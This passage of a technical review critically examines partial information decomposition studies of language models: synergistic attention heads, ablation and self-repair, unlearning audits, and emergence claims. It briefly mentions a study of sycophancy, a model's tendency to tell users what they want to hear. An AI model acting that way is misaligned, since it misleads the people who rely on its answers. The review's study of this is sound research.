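Whatever the ranking measures, it might still identify important heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested this by removing heads or experts one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and comparing the result with removal in five random orders. At each token, they calculated the *KL divergence* between the original model's probabilities for the next token, *p*, and those of the damaged model, *q*:

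$$D=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If the original model gives one token 90% and another 10%, and the damaged model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Both models processed the text that the original had written, so an early difference could not grow by leading to different replies. In all four models, removing synergistic units first changed the probabilities more than removing units at random.

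Probabilities can change without getting worse, so the team also measured accuracy on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. They added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads, the most redundant 25%, or a random 25%. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the synergistic heads, less when it was in random heads, and least when it was in the redundant heads.

Depth could also explain the difference, since the middle layers might matter more for reasons unrelated to synergy. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, the redundant heads are mostly at the two ends of the model, and random heads are spread across all layers, so neither comparison holds depth constant. In a model with 32 layers of eight heads, removing a random quarter of the heads would disable about two per layer. If the most synergistic quarter were all in the middle eight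 layers, removing them would disable attention there completely.

It isn't certain that depth would produce this result. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers removed or skipped middle layers with little loss, and one in which early layers mattered more. They suggest that the tasks in those studies didn't require the model to integrate much information. Riedl and Rosas illustrate the idea with the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but combining it with the purpose of the trip shows that the car has to come too. If this explanation is right, removing the core should do much more damage on such questions than on equally difficult ones that don't require combining facts. The published experiments don't make that comparison.

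Experiments that remove attention heads can control for depth. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) tested the effect of removing a model's "repetition heads", one of several functional groups, against two control groups. One was "novelty heads" from nearby layers, and the other was random heads drawn from layers in the same proportions and matched for the damage they caused. Removing the repetition heads made the model less accurate at its task, but it degraded the model's representation of concepts less than removing either control group did. Without the controls, the loss of accuracy could have suggested that the concepts depended on the repetition heads. An equivalent control for the synergistic core would compare the most and least synergistic heads within each layer.

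The results also depend on how a component is removed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) removed the output of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small before the model mixed it with other heads' outputs, and separately tried to remove it after the mixing. The two methods' effects on a copying task had a correlation of only 0.057, so the choice of method almost completely changed which heads looked important.

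Some heads do very little. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* found that on average more than 12% of heads were inactive in a given context, and that removing them changed accuracy on a broad test of knowledge by less than one percentage point. If many inactive heads rank as redundant, disturbing the redundant group would be harmless simply because those heads contribute little.

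### Training half of the heads

In their last experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tried to improve a model instead of damaging it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, while updating only the more synergistic half of its heads, the more redundant half or a random half. They used both supervised training, in which the model learned to imitate worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it received rewards for its attempts at problems. They ran each version five times.

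With supervised training, the choice of heads made no significant difference. With reinforcement learning, the synergistic half gave the best results on MATH, with an advantage (Hedges' *g*) of about 1.4 over random heads and about 5.0 over redundant ones. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a small correction for having few runs.

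These values are measured relative to the variation between runs, not in percentage points, so a large *g* can mean a small gain in accuracy. If accuracy typically varied by 0.3 points between runs, a *g* of 5 would be a gain of roughly 1.5 points. With five runs in each group, a *g* of 1.4 has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4, so the true advantage over random heads could be almost nothing or twice as large as estimated. The advantage over redundant heads is much more certain.

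For reinforcement learning, the team reported the best of six checkpoints from each run, chosen by accuracy on the same benchmark. If the six were equally good and their errors independent, the best would on average score about 1.3 standard deviations above its true accuracy. This inflates every group's result, especially for the group whose results vary most. The inflation is unlikely to explain a *g* of 5, but it could matter for the closer comparison with random heads.

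Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues link the contrast between the two kinds of training to earlier evidence that supervised training encourages memorisation and reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. But the supervised runs also used a different set of problems, so that difference in data could explain the contrast. Depth is a possible explanation here too, because the synergistic half is mostly in the middle of the model and the redundant half is mostly at its ends.

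### Repetitions and rival measures

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, found the same inverted U in Qwen3 and Gemma 3, using mathematics problems as prompts. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the synergistic region ran from layer 11 to layer 23. They used the same norms, time steps and two ΦID terms, and they defined redundancy by the MMI formula, although they labelled it I_min. Their abstract closely resembles the January paper's, which they do not cite. The study therefore shows that the result is repeatable, but it does not test the method independently.

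They also report that removing the most synergistic heads first caused a "performance crash of up to 400 percent". A score cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figure must refer to something that can rise, such as an error. Again, they did not control for depth. In a plot, the synergistic and redundant heads were mixed on an easy set of test questions and formed separate clusters on a harder set. Zhang and colleagues call this a physical phase transition, but they compared only two levels of difficulty, which is too few to show whether the change is abrupt.

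*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) used a different measure, based on which tokens each head attended to most strongly on 500 mathematics problems. By this measure, in contrast, every group of three heads tested in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama was redundant. In BERT, almost every pair of heads shared 6.215 nats of information (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). This is the natural logarithm of 500, the most that 500 examples can give. Each head probably attended to a different sequence of positions on every problem. Any one head would then be enough to identify the problem, and the measure would show redundancy whatever the heads were doing.

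Bouchaffra's results for TinyLlama are more informative. Each head's score is a measure of how varied its attention is, plus half the information it shares with every other head in its layer. The highest scores were in layers 8 to 16 of 22. Sharing information raises a head's score but lowers its synergy ranking, yet both measures peak in the middle layers. Synergy may therefore be only one of many properties that set those layers apart.

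*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) classifies the heads of models that process both pictures and text by masking one kind of input at a time. It labels heads with almost no information "redundant" and heads not dominated by one kind of input "synergy heads". PID inspired this scheme, but the labels don't correspond to PID's terms.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), removes heads in pairs and calls a pair synergistic if losing both has more effect than the two separate losses added together. For one pair in layer 22, the joint effect was 1.74 times the sum. This definition can reverse the labels that PID gives. The table shows how many bits about a target are lost when heads are removed:

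| Pair | Without the first | Without the second | Without both | Label from removal | Label from PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic | Redundant |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant | Synergistic |
| Two separate bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | Neither | Unique |

The sycophancy heads may therefore be backups for one another, which is almost the opposite of what an information theorist would understand by "synergistic".

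The language-model core has become evidence in other debates. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, describes the core as a place where many components jointly carry more information than any of them does alone. The original study measured only pairs of components, and almost any two sources that are not copies of each other would jointly carry more information than either does alone.

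### Is synergy fragile?

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues interpret their experiments as confirming the prediction that synergistic information is fragile because it is lost when any contributor fails, while redundant information survives in the remaining copies. Riedl and Rosas treat this as a general principle. The principle holds in the simplest cases, such as an exclusive-or pair and a pair of copies.

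The principle doesn't hold for every kind of synergy. The earlier code in which any two of three units reveal the target is synergistic but robust. The synergy that ΦID finds with MMI can be even less fragile. In the six-head model, the two middle heads have 0.64 bits of synergy, but removing one doesn't affect how well the other predicts its own future. The only loss is the 0.32 bits that the removed head carried about itself.

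The experiments also measured synergy with respect to the heads' future norms, but measured damage to the model's next-token probabilities or its answers to mathematics problems. Nothing in the theory implies that losing information about future norms should make a model worse at mathematics.

The redundancy result is also hard to interpret. Copies protect a network only if some survive, but the team disturbed the most redundant quarter of the heads at once. If those heads were mainly copies of one another, the damage should have been severe. The small effect could mean that further copies existed elsewhere, or that these heads contribute little to solving mathematics problems.

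So the interventions are reasonable evidence that the ranking identifies heads that matter in the models tested, but much weaker evidence that those heads matter because they are synergistic. Gutknecht and colleagues' average degree of vulnerability would address fragility more directly, because it measures how much information about a chosen target is lost when a single unit fails. If the target were the model's answer, the information and the damage would be on the same scale.

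## What do the measures tell an interpreter that probes and ablations do not?

A probe shows what a decoder can read from a unit, an ablation shows whether the output depends on that unit, and a decomposition shows how information about a variable is distributed across units. The experiments on synergistic heads combined decomposition with ablation, and much of the difficulty in interpreting them came from relating the two kinds of result.

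A probe can find information that the system doesn't use, and Hu and colleagues collect several examples. Experimenters can decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. Language models represent linguistic properties that their task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy in detecting a property doesn't reliably track how much the model depends on that property.

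A PID has the same weakness, because it relies on the same recordings. With the MMI definition, a PID of two units needs only three probe results, one for each unit and one for the pair. Other definitions need more detail, but calculating them never involves changing the network.

### Shared information and causal role

Suppose a network has to output a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and we remove a unit by holding it at zero. The table shows four ways to connect the output to two units. Redundancy and synergy are in bits, with the correct output as the target. A network that has lost the bit is still right half of the time.

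| Circuit | Accuracy without unit 1 | Accuracy without unit 2 | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold the bit, output copies unit 1 | 50% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Both hold the bit, output is on if either is on | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Both hold the bit, output is on only if both are on | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Units are random, output is their exclusive-or | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

The first three circuits have identical PIDs, but unit 2 is an unused copy in the first, a backup in the second and indispensable in the third. Redundancy protects a network only if its later parts can use whichever copy survives. The last two circuits respond identically to ablation, although one has only redundancy and the other only synergy.

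Probes on single units would also separate the last two circuits, since they could read the bit from either unit in one and from neither in the other. For pairs this simple, using both probes and ablations makes a PID unnecessary. A PID adds more when a pair has both redundancy and synergy, like the earlier cancelling pair, but then the result can depend on the definition.

The same labels can also describe the effects of removing features. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measures how much a feature improves a prediction when different sets of other features are present. The smallest improvement counts as unique. The improvement from the feature alone minus that minimum is redundant, and the largest improvement minus the improvement from the feature alone is synergistic. In one of the paper's examples, three features each contribute nothing until the other two are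 present, and then each contributes half a unit, all of it synergistic.

Under this rule, unit 1 is unique and unit 2 irrelevant in the first circuit, both units are redundant in the second, and both are synergistic in the third and fourth. These labels describe what the units do but no longer describe the information they hold, since the third circuit contains two copies of one bit. The number of sets to test also doubles with each added unit.

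### Information that reaches behaviour

Neuroscientists can rarely remove a chosen neuron from an animal in the middle of a task, so they have looked for signs of use in recordings. *Intersection information* is the part of a neuron's information about the stimulus that also informs the animal's choice. (ΔI, by contrast, concerns a hypothetical decoder that ignores correlations, whatever the animal does.) One definition uses two PIDs. With *S* for the stimulus, *R* for the neuron's response and *C* for the choice, it is

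$$II=\min\{\text{Red}(S;R,C),\ \text{Red}(C;R,S)\}$$

The first term is the information about the stimulus that the response and the choice share. The second is the information about the choice that the response and the stimulus share. Intersection information is zero if a neuron's response varies with the stimulus but the animal chooses at random, or if the response predicts the choice but does not vary with the stimulus. Koçillari and colleagues selected their auditory neurons using a similar criterion.

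Intersection information can still be positive for a neuron that the animal doesn't use. Suppose two neurons each indicate the correct side on 90% of trials, with independent noise, and the animal always chooses the side that neuron 1 indicates. Each neuron carries 0.53 bits about the stimulus. Neuron 1's intersection information is also 0.53 bits, but neuron 2's is 0.32 bits, because neuron 2 and the choice are both correlated with the stimulus.

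A simpler way to tell the two neurons apart is to hold the stimulus fixed, since only neuron 1 then predicts the animal's mistakes. Even this check would fail if the two neurons shared their noise. It can't be used in artificial networks without noise, but researchers can change a unit directly in those networks.

### When the rest of the network compensates

Direct intervention has its own complication, because later parts of a network can compensate for a removed unit, which researchers call *self-repair*. In a well-known 2023 case, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three heads, called name movers, help to produce "Mary". When the team removed them, eight other heads contributed more. In the same year, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that later layers in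 a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, compensated for removed layers. They called this the Hydra effect.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect in the GPT-2 case. Normally the model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57. Without the three name movers, the gap is still 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each group separately.

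Statistical redundancy cannot identify backups with certainty. In the first two circuits above, unit 2 has the same activity, the same redundancy with unit 1 and the same lack of effect when removed alone, but it is a backup in only one of them. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant unit if researchers know only each unit's activity, the output's sensitivity to it and the effect of removing it from the intact model. Their method therefore removes the main heads first, then measures how much more each remaining head matters.

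Plain correlation, though, did almost as well as the causal method of Gong and colleagues. They ranked heads by how strongly the norm of each head's output correlated with that of the name movers in the intact model. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 93% of the time, compared with 94% for their causal method and 60% for removing heads one at a time. The work on the synergistic core also used the norm, and this result shows that such a crude summary can carry useful information about which heads work together.

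The 93% is only slightly higher than layer position alone would give. All eight backups are in the last three of the model's 12 layers, so a ranking that simply put those layers first would score about 91%. This objection is weaker against the causal method, whose score fell to about 40% when Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth and damage.

The team also compared the selected heads by removing them along with the name movers. Removing the eight most correlated heads this way gave a score gap that differed by 1.79 from the gap after removing the documented backups. The difference was 0.99 for the causal method's eight heads and 1.24 for randomly chosen heads. But when the team instead prevented the selected heads from responding to the loss of the name movers, the gap fell more for the correlated heads (1.97) than for the causal method's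 (0.90). Correlation evidently finds heads that matter for the same task but doesn't show which are substitutes.

Self-repair may also occur without any component substituting for the ablated one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that ablating a component also removes opposition to it that was already present in the intact model. Suppose a core neuron adds 10 points to the score for the right answer, and a later neuron, responding in proportion to the core's signal, subtracts 3. The total is 7. Removing the core's signal takes away the 10 points but also stops the later neuron from subtracting 3, so the total falls by only 7 and the later neuron seems to have compensated for part of the loss.

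A partial information decomposition (PID) would classify the two neurons as redundant because either one's activity reveals the other's. But the later neuron is a counterweight and cannot produce the right answer when the core is removed.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The team varied the signal in these core neurons from its normal value (λ = 1) through zero to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict:

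$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

The first term is what the component contributes regardless of the core, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. A component that switched on only when the core failed would not follow a straight line. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as expected of counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well.

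The size of γ correlated at 0.55 to 0.82 with how closely the component's incoming weights matched the core's output, so an interpreter can partly predict self-repair from the weights before ablating anything. But the team studied one task and chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights could be quite different for other tasks or components.

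This account is compatible with real backups. A head can support the right answer on balance and still be held back in proportion to the main heads' signal. Such a head has a positive first term and a negative slope. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M by removing ten heads that retrieve earlier text. Backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copying opposed the answer less. Blocking only the direct path from the retrieval heads to the later ones still made the suppression heads oppose the answer less, but it did not make the backup heads contribute more. The two responses therefore seem to depend on different routes through the network.

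### Knowledge that survives unlearning

*Unlearning* means altering a trained model to remove what it learned from particular data, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their information. Researchers usually test it by looking at the model's answers, which can change while the information remains in the model. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used PID to check for remaining information. Their sources were a model's final-layer activity before and after unlearning, and their target was whether a text belonged to the data being unlearned. They called redundant information "residual knowledge" and information unique to the original model "unlearned knowledge".

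Goel and colleagues estimated redundancy by training one simple decoder on each of the two versions of a model being compared and requiring the decoders to make the same predictions. They tested five unlearning methods on three models, using a benchmark about 200 invented authors. For Llama, residual knowledge ranged from 0.41 bits after the crudest method, which trains the model to do worse on the unwanted data, to 0.08 bits after RMU, which alters internal representations. A model retrained without the unwanted data had 0.002 bits.

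The audit sometimes contradicted the usual test, which compares a model's outputs with those of a retrained model. On Gemma, a method called NPO scored better than RMU on that test (0.73 to 0.56) but left more residual knowledge (0.23 bits to 0.07). Residual knowledge also correlated with the success of attacks that recover forgotten data, at 0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

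However, the estimates are inconsistent with PID's equations. Residual and unlearned knowledge should add up to what the original model held, so the sum should be the same for every unlearning method. For Llama, the sums range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, a spread almost as large as the difference in residual knowledge between the best and worst methods. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy because it was the same in all three models.

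An ordinary probe on the unlearned model would probably have given that ranking too. Such a probe measures redundancy plus any information unique to the unlearned model, and unlearning should add little unique information. Goel and colleagues themselves used such probes to show that forgotten data leaves traces.

PID would not help either if unlearning scrambled the model's activity whenever a forgotten text appeared. Membership in the forgotten set would then be easy to decode from the model both before and after unlearning, so the redundancy would be high even if the model had lost the knowledge.

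The original model may be more useful for deciding whether to answer individual questions. Goel and colleagues made the unlearned model decline to answer when both decoders classified a question as forgotten data with high confidence. For Llama after RMU, this raised the score on the usual test from 0.72 to 0.83, while declining whenever the model was uncertain raised it to 0.77. The decoder rule uses only the two decoders' outputs and needs no decomposition.

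### Repetitive steps in reasoning

Halder and colleagues applied PID to the text that reasoning models write before answering. The final answer was the target, and the sources were the current step and all the text before it. If x and y vary independently and the answer is 3x + 2y, the steps "3x" and "2y" are largely synergistic, while a later step that repeats the sum is redundant. They called a step repetitive if its redundancy with the earlier text was more than 1.25 times the larger of its synergy and its unique information.

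Probabilities can't be estimated from a single chain of reasoning, so Halder and colleagues had another model write up to 50 versions of each problem with different numbers and the same steps. They then converted the earlier text, the current step and the answer into lists of numbers and sorted each of the three into ten clusters. About 50 examples are therefore spread over as many as 1,000 combinations of clusters, so chance patterns can easily look like information.

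On a benchmark in which annotators had marked redundant steps, PID was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a measure of how much information each step adds about the answer and 51.6% for text similarity. PID beat both baselines, but they were no better than guessing if redundant and other steps were about equally common. Asking a language model directly whether a step repeats earlier work would be a more demanding comparison.

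The evidence about efficiency is weaker. The number of repetitive steps correlated with reasoning length at 0.73 to 0.95, but longer reasoning has more steps that could count as repetitive. Halder and colleagues also averaged over groups of similar length, which tends to strengthen a correlation. When they trained a smaller model on examples with fewer repetitive steps, it wrote shorter reasoning with similar accuracy. Training on the shorter of the two available examples for each problem might have worked as well.

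The method measures repetition in the text, but a redundant step isn't necessarily wasted, since it can check an earlier calculation. To find out whether a step matters, researchers would have to delete or alter it and let the model continue.

### Combining pictures and questions

In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) compared 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. They treated the picture and the text as the sources and the model's own answer as the target. To find out what each source contributed alone, they replaced the other with random noise of similar size. They then estimated Bertschinger and colleagues' measure with a neural network.

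Redundancy and information unique to the picture were small throughout, so most of the variation lay in synergy and in information unique to the text. On two benchmarks of general visual questions and object recognition, models with more synergy were more accurate, with correlations of about 0.75. On tests of relations between objects and of medical knowledge, the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.43. Some model families, such as InternVL, consistently showed more synergy, while others, such as Gemma 3, relied more on the text alone.

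Xiu and colleagues also followed one model, LLaVA-1.5, through training. Synergy stayed low while the model learned to align pictures with text and rose once it trained on questions about pictures.

The simplest alternative is to remove the picture and measure how far accuracy falls. Across models, this drop correlated with synergy at 0.81 and 0.74 on the first two benchmarks. This is expected because a picture of a dog doesn't determine whether the answer is A or B until the model has read the question. Almost any use of the picture therefore appears as synergy, whether the model combines the picture and question in a sophisticated way or just looks up one object.

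Net synergy, which requires no definition of redundancy, tracked accuracy about as well as synergy did:

| Benchmark | Correlation of accuracy with synergy | Correlation of accuracy with net synergy |
|---|---|---|
| General visual questions (MMBench) | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Presence of objects (POPE) | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Relations between objects (Reefknot) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Medical pictures (PMC-VQA) | 0.43 | 0.59 |

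Since redundancy was small, the full decomposition had little left to separate. It does put the models' reliance on text and on pictures on one scale. Unlike measuring accuracy with the picture removed, it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but neither does measuring how much the model's answers change without the picture. Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that "PID is correlational".

### Does emergence require synergy?

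Riedl and Rosas make a more ambitious case for PID. Researchers often call a system emergent when the whole seems to do more than its parts, whether those parts are attention heads, cooperating AI agents, or a person and a chatbot. Riedl and Rosas argue that such claims can't be compared or disputed without a common criterion. They propose that behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task.

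They describe three tests. One looks for synergy between pairs of parts about the pair's joint future. Another asks whether some overall property of the system predicts its future in a way that the parts do not. The most practical one subtracts what each part says about the next value of an overall property *V* from what *V*'s present value says about it:

$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

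Redundancy can hide synergy in this score, as it can in net synergy, but the score can also be positive when the units don't interact. For example, let *V* be the sum of ten non-interacting units with Gaussian activity, each with a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value. *V* carries 1.20 bits about its own next value. The units carry 0.06 bits each about that same value, or 0.61 in total, so the score is +0.59 bits. Researchers often correct the score using shuffled data, but this removes the problem only if the shuffling preserves each unit's correlation with its own next value.

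The basic criterion is also easy to satisfy. Agreement between independent sources counts as synergy, so two independent thermometers would carry synergistic information about the temperature. If emergence requires synergy, a system without it is not emergent, but finding some synergy rules out very little.

Their experiment with AI agents has better controls. Ten agents each proposed a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Both the pairwise test and the practical test were positive, including against a comparison designed to account for persistence. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the combination did, which suggests that the agents needed both a common goal and different roles. A study that measured only net synergy could have missed this, so measuring the two separately seems to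 have been useful here.

The argument about people and AI is less direct. In a study by Riedl and Weidmann, people with AI assistance improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. Riedl and Rosas rule out the person's own knowledge, the AI's knowledge and their overlap as explanations, and conclude that the rest must be synergy. By definition, they also count it as synergy if the AI merely helped someone recall something, so an object used as a reminder would count as a source of synergy too.

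Riedl and Rosas answer four objections. The first is that simpler measures are enough, and they reply that PID need not replace those measures but explains what they capture. They say researchers may also use O-information, but still need the distinction between synergy and redundancy to interpret it. Other frameworks describe which parts interact, but Riedl and Rosas respond that these do not identify the type of information involved. Critics may also say that heads, agents and human-AI teams are too different to compare, and Riedl and Rosas accept that only successful predictions can settle this.

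If simpler measures are enough, as the first two replies imply, PID's main contribution is a vocabulary. That vocabulary is useful because different studies of attention heads use "synergy" to mean opposite things, but researchers can adopt it without estimating a PID.

Riedl and Rosas also offer five conjectures. They describe only one, the account of grokking discussed earlier, as partially supported. The table lists the other four:

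| Conjecture | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Models fail where a task requires irreducible combination of facts | Failures follow the synergy a task needs, not its difficulty for people | Models capture synergistic information less easily than redundant information |
| Writing out reasoning spreads synergy over many tokens | Reasoning models need less synergy for each token | Correct steps add information about the answer |
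| Splitting instructions over several turns disrupts synergy | The loss grows with the synergy a task needs | Performance drops sharply as soon as there are two turns |
| Thinking about another's beliefs shifts a system towards synergy | People who do this well activate a model's synergistic core more | Separate findings in models, groups of agents and people |

The evidence for these four conjectures is earlier results that fit them, and most of it has other possible explanations. For example, a model might do worse over two turns because it commits to a guess after the first, which Riedl and Rosas list as one way of losing synergy. Testing their prediction that redundant tasks should not show this loss would better distinguish the explanations, provided the tasks were equally difficult in a single turn.
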